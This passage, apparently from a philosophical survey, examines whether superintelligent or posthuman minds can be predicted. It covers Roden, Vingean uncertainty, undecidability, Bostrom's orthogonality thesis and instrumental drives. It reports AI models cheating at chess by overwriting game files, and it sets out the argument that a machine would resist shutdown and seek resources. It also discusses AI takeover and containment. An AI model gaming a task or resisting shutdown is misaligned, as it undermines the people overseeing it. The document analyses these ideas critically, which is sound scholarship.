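Roden, following the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, argues that the puzzle returns. The doorkeeper's behaviour fits the rule "admit anyone with a ticket". It also fits "admit ticket holders born within five miles" if nobody from further away has turned up yet, and "admit no one" if every admission was a mistake. If he has one particular rule in mind, he already has the kind of thought that Brandom was trying to explain. If he doesn't, nothing determines which rule is in force.

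Someone could say that the rule is whichever one a competent interpreter would find there. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (2019), Roden argues that Wilfrid Sellars, an important influence on Brandom, ends up relying on interpreters in the same way. But humans are the only clear examples of competent interpreters, and we can't work out which minds are possible from a theory that doesn't explain what makes an interpreter competent.

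A blog essay, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), suggests that Brandom tries to answer this criticism in parts of his later work on Hegel. He could also be right that thinkers must share norms even if he cannot explain how norms began, just as people knew that a fire needs air long before they could explain burning. But people had learned this from a great many fires, while Brandom modelled his account of reason on one species. Without an explanation of how norms began, there is not much reason to extend his account to every possible thinker.

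### Could there be a wholly untranslatable mind?

Davidson also attacked the idea of a way of thinking so different from ours that we could translate none of it. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he argued that nothing could show that a creature thought this way. We have grounds for counting its noises as speech only if we can treat some of them as true or false claims, and to do that we must start translating them. He also argued that we cannot call its sentences true but untranslatable, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation into one we understand.

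He allowed that translation could fail in places. But an interpreter can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement. If a creature seemed wrong about everything, the interpreter couldn't tell what its beliefs were about. So a posthuman could have any number of concepts that humans lack, but if it had thoughts at all, humans could understand some of them.

Roden's answers to this are not very consistent with each other. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he comes close to agreeing. He says there are no grounds for calling posthumans uninterpretable in principle, because that would require a fixed limit on human understanding, and such a limit would be part of the human essence that he rejects. People might fail to understand a posthuman at first and succeed later, perhaps with the help of intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways. He also imagines a research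 programme called "Posthuman Studies".

In his later, bolder papers, Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. He assumes, as Davidson did, that mental states depend on physical states but that nobody can infer them from physical facts. If so, a hyperplastic agent could never work out how its next change would affect its beliefs and desires. Roden concludes that the agent would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and that humans could not use them to interpret it either.

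The conclusion does not follow so easily. People cannot infer one another's beliefs from facts about neurons, yet find the concept of belief extremely useful. They also know roughly what coffee or a sleepless night will do to them. A hyperplastic agent might likewise learn from experience what its alterations usually do, unless it changes too quickly for any pattern to last. And a biologist can explain a frog's behavior by its hunger, although the frog has no concept of hunger. Roden himself says that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and that he offers the example to correct parochial ideas, not as a proof.

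The hyperplastic also raises the question of whether there could be an agent that nobody could recognise as one. Roden presents this as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla holds that agency extends beyond our ability to recognise it. Charybdis, whose view resembles Davidson's, thinks it absurd that a concept could cover things no one could apply it to. Roden replies that if Charybdis is right, "agent" means only what people's present practices count as an agent, and we can't use those practices to predict what technology might produce.

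He has a point, because a process that no one would call an agent could still take a planet apart. In *Posthuman Life*, an agent had to be at least a self-maintaining system, one that could exploit the world to survive. A hyperplastic agent might have no fixed structure to maintain, so in the 2018 paper Roden drops this requirement too. But he admits that he then has no criterion for telling when a disconnection has occurred. The claim that there may be posthumans nobody could identify would be difficult to refute or to use.

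### Negarestani and the power to be correct

Reza Negarestani, who wrote *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), agrees with Roden more than one might expect. In *reengineering philosophy*, a conversation with Mackay about the book, Negarestani refuses to make human experience the benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could do anything a human mind can. He asks why such a machine would want to make coffee that tastes good to humans.

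However, Negarestani defines intelligence by what it does, and he takes from Hegel the idea that it requires a community and a shared language. His book follows an imaginary automaton, Kanzi, named after a bonobo that learned artificial languages. He gives Kanzi one ability after another until it can think about an objective world and answer for its judgements.

*The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's work, describes a long-running dispute between people who see intelligence as the power to be correct and people who see it as mere power. Negarestani takes the first side and scorns what he calls a "benighted cult of posthumanism". He thinks a mind does more than survive or accumulate rewards, because it can ask whether what it thinks and does is right. On this view, posthumans could have very strange bodies and experiences, and humans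 could still discuss the posthumans' reasons with them, if the humans could keep up.

Roden replies that there is no good reason to think every serious intelligence must take part in discourse. He and Negarestani disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Negarestani separates intelligence proper from "intelligent behaviours" such as problem solving, which he thinks algorithms can capture. A machine that solved problems superbly but never gave reasons might not count as intelligent in his sense, but people living with it would still want to predict its behaviour.

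A more substantial argument for Negarestani's side is that an agent that develops new technology has to find and correct its own mistakes, so it must somehow distinguish a theory that works from one that only seems to. This is a good reason to expect any very capable mind to have some standard of correctness, but a weaker reason to expect a community, because a single system might check some of its parts against others. Some followers of Wittgenstein would deny that this was real checking, but they would then have to explain what real checking is, which raises the doorkeeper problem again.

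### Making posthumans in order to know them

Roden concludes that if reflection cannot reveal what posthumans would be like, people can find out only by making posthumans or becoming them. This is his way out of what he calls the "posthuman impasse". The impasse is that people who develop powerful technologies may be unable to judge whether the posthumans that might result would be a good or a bad thing, but it would be irresponsible for them to ignore the possibility.

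Roden expects a disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it would result from a process over time but nobody could infer it from how the process began. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal logic, which later became a basis for programming languages. Nobody then could have foreseen the effects of such an abstract subject, and Roden sees no reason to think that people today are better placed. He argues that because people have an interest in evaluating posthumans, they also have an interest in bringing about the conditions that would let them do so.

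Those conditions might include a catastrophe. Roden cites Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to follow and break up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. A precautionary principle would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to risk such a catastrophe. Roden answers that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-run effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give a technology up. A milder rule would require some evidence of danger before anyone restricted a technology, but he thinks this evidence will appear only when a disconnection is already close. The reviewer of *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees and expects people to flag dangerous technologies too late.

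None of this shows that anyone should create posthumans. Someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous has an interest in finding out, but she doesn't have to eat it. If the warning signs will come too late to be useful, that is a reason to stop sooner. Roden claims only that seeking to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution, but the experiment might teach people less than he hopes. By his own account, observing one emergent event helps to predict others of the same type, but disconnections could happen in very different ways, so a peaceful colony of uploads would be poor evidence about an artificial mind that wasn't copied from a human.

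Another problem is who decides, because the risk would fall on people who had not agreed to it. Roden acknowledges in the 2018 paper that the change could alter both who takes part in the decision and the standards they judge by, so nobody could deliberate about it without prejudging the result. If people became posthuman and approved of the change, their approval would do little to reassure those who had stayed human.

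The Notre Dame reviewer adds that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents. Roden's account of moral autonomy concentrates on reflection and deliberation and, in the reviewer's opinion, neglects motivation and emotion. A posthuman might reason brilliantly about what it ought to do without caring whether it does it. The reviewer was therefore a little surprised by the book's optimistic ending, where Roden suggests that an apparent moral danger might be a chance to explore valuable states of being that humans know nothing about.

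### From "no known limit" to "probably very different"

Roden usually writes that posthumans "might" or "could" be unlike humans, and he says explicitly that they might be social creatures who talk. He has given no argument that they would probably be very strange, although readers can easily take his claims that way.

If a friend tells you she has a new pet, you would guess a cat or a dog, even though nothing you know rules out a tarantula, because you know something about how people choose pets. Nobody has comparable evidence about posthumans, so any guess about them should be much less confident, with probability spread widely over familiar minds as well as strange ones. Most of "mind space", the set of all possible minds, is probably strange, but that would make posthumans likely to be strange only if they were a random sample from it.

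By Roden's definition, every posthuman descends from the Wide Human. Some would start from human brains, and others from machines that humans had designed for human purposes. This inheritance might fade, like Vinge's drop of dye, but it is some evidence about what the early posthumans would be like. A community of uploaded people that ran its own power stations and made its own spare parts would count as posthuman, yet its members might at first be no stranger to us than other people are.

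Roden has shown that people should not assume that every mind has a feature just because they cannot imagine thinking without it. He is arguing against relying on knowledge that comes from reflecting on human experience and reason. Physics, competition or the study of a particular design might still reveal limits on how posthumans could differ from us, and he would count those as empirical discoveries. His arguments also concern what posthumans would experience and whether humans could follow their reasons, but someone who understood neither might still predict what a posthuman would bring about.

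## The view that outcomes can be predicted where actions cannot

Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once tried to write a similar story. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's recollection of this. It is an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI. If you could predict exactly what someone smarter than you would do, you would be that smart yourself. An author can spend a month on a plan that his character thinks of in a second, but he can't write down a plan cleverer than any he could ever come up with. Arbital calls this Vinge's Law.

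Yudkowsky accepts this about actions but not about outcomes. "Vingean uncertainty" means being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the outcome. The name honours Vinge, but the view contradicts his remark that things are completely unknowable beyond the Singularity.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well as it did. Its programmers wanted it to play far better than they could, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to say that where perfect play is out of reach, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The programmers still knew that Deep Blue's moves would be aimed at winning, and the stronger they believed it was, the more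 confident they could be that it would win.

A belief about who will win is more than a summary of beliefs about individual moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary second player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities.

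Your expectations about the next move are now the same for both opponents. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a good chance against RandomBlue, which will sooner or later blunder its queen. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you suspect that the move is stronger than you realize, and you expect to lose sooner. You would be more hopeful if RandomBlue made the same move, because a random choice that you thought so unlikely is probably a blunder.

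This is possible only because you can't work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. A mind that could trace every continuation could calculate the likely result from the probabilities of the moves. For you, knowing that one player is skilled and trying to win adds information that isn't in your list of moves.

*Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't guess whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you expect to arrive, and you would expect it just as firmly if your friend lived on the other side of town. You don't need to know the roads yourself to expect this, but you do need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

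### What the Elo formula adds

Chess has a standard way of putting numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the formula gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a lead of 800, it gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's expected score by roughly ten.

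Suppose a club player faces an opponent rated 400 points above her, and then one rated 800 points above her. Her prediction that she will lose becomes much safer, but her guesses at individual moves do not improve, because she still has only her own knowledge of chess. She can predict some moves against anybody, such as the only legal way out of check. Otherwise she would guess the same move for both opponents, and the stronger one probably has more good reasons to play something else.

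Some people predict outcomes with extreme confidence. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer offers to bet his life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. He thinks it would win a hundred games before they won one, with moves they could not understand.

But d is calculated from games that people or programs have already played, under the same rules and from the same starting position. A superintelligence would have no rating against humanity. The formula shows how we can become more confident about an outcome without learning more about the moves, but nobody can use it to calculate the odds in a contest that has never taken place.

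### Pinballs and thermostats

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected. One pointed out that nobody can predict how a pinball will bounce, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another reader answered that if you knew the probability of each bounce, you could work out that the ball would reach the bottom without knowing what it was "trying" to do. To predict the outcome of Kasparov's game, you need to know that he wants to win as well as the probability of each move.

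A third reader gave the example of a thermostat. If you set it to 20 degrees Celsius, you can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He didn't find this strange, because a control system varies its actions to produce a particular result.

I think most engineers would agree with him, and his example makes Yudkowsky's idea both less mysterious and more limited. A thermostat has hardly any intelligence, yet its outcome is predictable because it keeps correcting the temperature towards a fixed target and the heating has enough power to reach it. Nobody can predict the temperature without knowing the setting, and even someone who knows it will be wrong if the boiler is too small for a cold night.

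### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. It is a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of what it sets out to show and derives an absurdity:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
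3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So the supposition is false.

The argument reaches a contradiction only if the person predicts every decision. Someone who predicted nine in ten could not make all the same decisions. She might still lose every game of chess, if the one move in ten she missed was always the brilliant one, but her predictions would be far better than chance. Yampolskiy agrees that statistical prediction remains possible and says that his result only limits how good it can be. He also agrees that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between.

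Making the same decisions also requires the predictions to arrive in time. A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle asked whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. They could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who got through one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. The article says only that Deep Blue's makers gave up predicting its moves "without machine aid".

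Making the same decisions as a genius does not always make someone a genius. A person who secretly copies a chess program's moves from his phone is no better at chess for it. A superintelligence might also announce its decision. If it truthfully said that it would switch itself off at noon, a child could predict that it would.

The proof shows that nobody can work out all of a superintelligence's decisions in time, unaided, from their own understanding of the problems it faces, which is a narrower result than its conclusion suggests. Engineers therefore can't check such a machine by writing down beforehand everything it will do. Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. The proof doesn't support this, because an engineer who could show that none of the machine's available decisions was dangerous wouldn't need to know which one it would make,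 though showing that may not be possible.

### What undecidability results add

A different argument against prediction comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible because of limits on computing itself. It relies on Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish running, which is known as the halting problem.

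In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply this to safety by imagining an AI that runs another program and starts hurting people if that program finishes. To determine whether the AI is safe, a checker would have to determine whether the other program finishes. No checker can do this for every program, so no checker can correctly classify every possible AI as safe or unsafe.

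They also explain why this is less alarming than it sounds. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, but people build reliable calculators because they only have to write one program they can check, rather than judge every possible program. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, extends the impossibility to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so it applies to spreadsheets as well as superintelligences.

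Undecidability also doesn't depend on intelligence. A short program can search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture and stop if it finds one. You would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program will stop. A superintelligent checker would face the same general limit as a human one. The limit applies to questions about what a program will ever do, with no bound on time. You can find out what a program does in its first billion steps by running it that long, provided you know its inputs. That doesn't help much if running the program is dangerous or if its inputs will come from the outside world.

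The result does give a reason not to take safety for granted. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe, and point out that a highly intelligent system, unlike a calculator, could probably run any program. That seems reasonable, although such a system's treatment of people need not depend on the program's output.

They add an argument of their own, which is meant to cover particular systems too. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will end before it deliberates. If people had a simple method of predicting with certainty whether a system would do harm, the system could apply that method to itself and learn its decision early, so no such method can exist. They admit that the argument doesn't work for probabilities, because people often predict their own decisions fairly well. For example, you can be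 confident without deliberating that you won't have ice cream for dinner. Given the stakes, they want any probabilistic method to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no such method for systems of this kind. But a prediction that is too uncertain to justify building a machine can still be much better than no prediction.

The large-scale behaviour of a system may be predictable even when there is no shortcut for calculating its exact state. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Nobody can find the exact state of some of these grids without running every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduce their large-scale behaviour without the small details.

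### Moves that nobody has thought of

A chess player who can't predict an opponent's next move can at least list the possible ones, but outside chess people often can't do even that. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within chess but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't tip the board over.

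Greater intelligence brings no advantage in a small enough domain. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against anyone who knows the basic strategy. The exception is a machine that can act outside the game. If it could turn its own circuits into a radio, for example, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

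An agent is "strongly" uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of bringing in water from the river. He would not have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a better solution, even if he had found it on a complete list of options, because air conditioners depend on facts about pressure, heat and electricity that nobody had yet discovered.

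How often humans would be in his position depends on the domain. One consideration Yampolskiy collects is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so a superintelligence could probably find ways of influencing people that would surprise everyone. Chemistry is much better understood, and there is good reason to think no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

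A domain is "rich" when it contains too many strategies for people to search and its known rules don't exclude surprises. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* uses chess again as an example, this time played by people in a room. You could annoy your opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch the pieces when he isn't looking, or pay the referee. Any of these could affect who wins, though the rules of chess don't include them.

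Fortune (2025) reported an experiment with a similar result. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, told several AI models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and gave them access to the computer's command line to enter their moves. Many of the models cheated, either by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by overwriting the files that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were both quick to cheat.

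Anyone who compared chess ratings would have predicted a win for Stockfish, and would probably have been right as long as the models played chess. But some of the models tried to win by editing a file instead, which was hard to foresee even though the goal was clear from their instructions.

### Knowing the goal

Yudkowsky claimed to know Kasparov's goals only "within the confines of the chess board", where the rules define winning. No known rules define a superintelligence's goals in the same way.

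Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum press this objection hardest. They question the claim that people needn't predict what an AI will do as long as they know its utility function, meaning the ranking of outcomes that guides its choices, because it's unclear how people would know it. If a utility function only summarises what a system tends to do, as when someone says that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them, then people must already know the behaviour to know the function. If the system acquires its goals in training, they may not be the ones its makers intended. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors, and if given a tin of paint, it would start painting the ground. Programmers could solve the problem by writing the goals in directly, but the most promising AI systems don't work that way.

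The objection is a little too strong for past behaviour. People infer one another's aims from what they have done before, and using the past as evidence for the future is not circular. Arbital suggests doing the same for AI. If a short description covers the results of everything an agent has done so far, we can treat that description as its goal and expect future results to fit it. This works well for a thermostat but badly for the robot, because every run through the maze fits both goals equally well, much as everything Roden's doorkeeper did fitted several rules.

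Nick Bostrom proposed another way to narrow down the goal in his 1998 comments on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes. He reasoned that because people will create the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, and that it could use its technology to make the world conform to them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into the state that best satisfies one of them. This assumes that the makers succeed in passing on their values, which the makers of the red-floor robot failed to do.

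Arbital also replies that people can sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goal. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. This leads to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would use some of the same means.

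### Stockfish against the world

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the chess comparison on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that predicting the behavior of a superintelligence is impossible in some respects. They couldn't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They say the same of AIs that steer the real world. The smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

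Predicting that a superintelligence will get whatever it wants leaves open what it wants. If it wants people to flourish, they will. Vingean uncertainty alone therefore gives no reason to expect everyone to die. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a claim about what such a machine would want, or about what it would do on the way to almost any goal, and a claim that it would be strong enough to win.

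Reviewers doubted that the case for AI doom was complete (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*; Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*). In the comments on the second review, readers argued about whether a superintelligence would have to predict chaotic systems precisely to control them. One said it wouldn't, because fairly simple systems can control the extremely chaotic plasma in a fusion reactor by reacting fast. The person who replied agreed that this was a good point, but maintained that Yudkowsky and others tend to overstate what intelligence can do.

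The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the fullest version of that complaint. It argues that even a mediocre chess player would beat a mind a hundred times smarter than any human if that mind started with only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, a great human player would probably win consistently if the opponent started 30 seconds late. The essay compares a lone agent trying to defeat every nation on Earth, in a game it calls Conquer the World, to a StarCraft player starting with a single drone on a map already covered with enemy bases. It suggests that a mind that can't even predict next week's weather couldn't win that game.

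The point about weather is the weakest. As a reader replied, you don't need a forecast if your plan will work in any weather. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

The point about resources is much stronger. Chess ratings predict results so well partly because both sides start with the same pieces. Even Stockfish can't win from every position, and it sometimes rates a position as winning when it isn't. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which the program has extra pieces and recommends a line that leads only to a draw. It concludes that an AI could defeat humanity without being better than people at everything, since Stockfish easily beats every human despite these lapses. But those wins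 come in games from the normal starting position, and they aren't evidence of what position an AI would start from in the real world.

If the AI has only a king and pawns, people can still predict the outcome of the game, but they predict that the human will win. So the critics and Yudkowsky could agree about Vingean uncertainty and disagree about which side would have the stronger pieces. Another reader of The Intrinsic Perspective thought the essay had this wrong. He wrote that people would be so tempted to let a superior AI make their decisions that they would hand over control themselves, which would put humans in the no-win scenario.

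## The view that goals, competition and physics constrain any intelligence

Nick Bostrom thinks people can predict a fair amount about what a superintelligence would want. But *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) begins with a claim that makes this look harder.

### Any intelligence, any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant artificial mind could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. The exceptions he allows include very simple systems, which can't hold very complicated goals, and minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

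Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an intelligent agent could have goals that some philosophers consider irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be extremely good at planning to meet his goals, for example by getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

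Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think the premise that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control requires general intelligence, the broad kind people have. They think another premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that at least one premise is false if it doesn't. A mind with general intelligence could ask whether counting sand was worth doing, and a mind that couldn't ask this might not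 be general enough to outwit everyone.

A defender can answer that a mind can think about a goal without giving it up. An atheist historian may understand perfectly well why monks fast and feel no urge to join them. A sand-counting machine might likewise follow every argument against counting sand and use what it learned to predict the people who found those arguments convincing. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a very general mind with a silly goal is possible. Müller and Cannon are right that the argument for danger also depends on such a goal surviving the ways people actually build general minds.

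The orthogonality thesis concerns only which goals an intelligent system could have, so it can't be used to predict which goals are likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

### Three ways to predict a motive

Bostrom offers three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives even so:

- **Design.** If its makers can give it a goal that lasts, then it will pursue that goal.
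- **Inheritance.** If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep some of that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some things, such as resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so a superintelligence will probably pursue them whatever it finally wants.

In 1998, Bostrom also proposed predicting a superintelligence from its design, by listing the values its makers might hold. He called this the track hypothesis because each value defines a track, and once events are on a track, they continue until the world contains as much of that value as possible. He thought a superintelligence that turned the matter of the universe into park benches was possible, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

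Even a forecaster who knew which value a posthuman intelligence would pursue might have trouble describing the result. If the value were pleasure, she would have to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody knows how to do that.

A bigger problem is that the list of possible goals may be much too short. In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought it was probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. If so, the mistake is quite likely, and the forecaster has to add all the goals that nobody chose to her list. She would then have to rely heavily on instrumental reasons to predict what a superintelligence would do.

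### From a goal to a drive

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already developed that idea. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether systems that redesign themselves would behave predictably, and answered that they would show four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He prefers not to call these drives, because most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

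Take the machine that calculates pi and the machine that counts sand. Their goals are unrelated, but the same argument for self-preservation applies to both:

1. The machine's goal concerns the future, and the machine can affect how well things turn out by the standard of that goal.
2. If somebody switches the machine off, it can do nothing more for the goal.
3. Nobody will do the work as well in its absence.
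4. So the goal will go better if the machine keeps running.
5. The machine can do something to prevent people from switching it off, and this costs less than it gains.
6. The machine does whatever serves its goal best.
7. So it will try to prevent people from switching it off.

Neither machine has to fear death or value its own existence. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a short version of the argument, which is that a chess robot can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while grown men in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

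The argument is valid, or nearly so, but several of its premises can fail. The third fails if the owner has a second pi machine ready to carry on. Bostrom accepts this. He thinks that for software that can copy itself, the survival of a particular machine may hardly matter, and the software has reason to preserve its goal instead. The first premise seems to fail for the sand counter once it has counted the last grain. Bostrom replies with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it may go on checking, and gathering resources for more checks, as long as nothing else would serve its goals better. A designer could prevent this by giving the machine a further goal of saving electricity, or by having it accept 99 per cent certainty.

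The case for acquiring resources is similar. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot would seek computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro said in a 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk*, that such a robot would have no built-in concern about whom it hurt in getting them, and would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The derivation doesn't depend on this comparison to a human.

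### Pressure from competitors

The sixth step assumes that the machine consistently does what serves its goal, but nobody has to build a machine that way. Omohundro answers that inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could drive in a circle for ever, paying for petrol on each leg and ending up no better off by your own standards. Anyone who noticed could charge you each time you switched cities. Rivals in an economy have a reason to look for such weaknesses and take your money, and competing species exploit each other's weaknesses in a similar way, so the survivors will tend to act as if they were maximising something.

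In 1998 Bostrom also expected competition to make posthumans more predictable. If there were many independent agents, he wrote, some of their behaviour would follow from economic rationality. This sort of forecast has an advantage over most others because it applies to a population, so the forecaster doesn't need to understand any individual member. Some posthumans might well give away everything they own, but a forecaster could still expect those who don't to own most things later.

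But competition only puts an agent at a disadvantage for weaknesses that somebody finds and exploits. Bostrom notes that an agent that never meets a clever bookie, or refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves itself the effort of fixing them. He also takes seriously the possibility of a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so nobody would be there to exploit its odd habits. Omohundro thinks a self-improving machine would remove its weaknesses anyway, provided the repair took few enough resources, because it would consider every way someone might exploit it in future. The pressure towards rationality is therefore weakest for a mind without competitors, whose habits would also matter most to everyone else.

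### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, where each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent collects as much reward as it can, but later rewards count for less. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, and an agent with γ near 1 is patient.

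They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s, averaged over many reward functions, is

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it gets whatever it does. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state expects 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in the better of two states expects 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

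A simple example shows why most reward functions favour keeping options open. An agent can end up permanently shut down or permanently in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. In the other 18, a patient agent avoids shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for many environments, where "most" means at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later raised the figure to at least three quarters for one small example. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

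None of this relies on human psychology, which answers the charge that people who worry about power-seeking are merely anthropomorphising. But the theorems assume a good deal:

- The agent acts optimally. Trained systems don't, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to them.
- The agent is patient. If γ is 0, it cares only about the next state, and having more options after that makes no difference.
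- Rewards attach to states, and every way of shuffling them counts equally. Engineers choose rewards for a purpose, so a count of shuffles is not a probability that a real machine will have a certain goal.
- The environment has the right symmetries, with the larger set of options containing something like a copy of the smaller one.

"Power" in this sense also need not be power over anyone. A robot that stays in a corridor with three open doors has more power than one that locks itself in a cupboard.

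### Goals drawn at random

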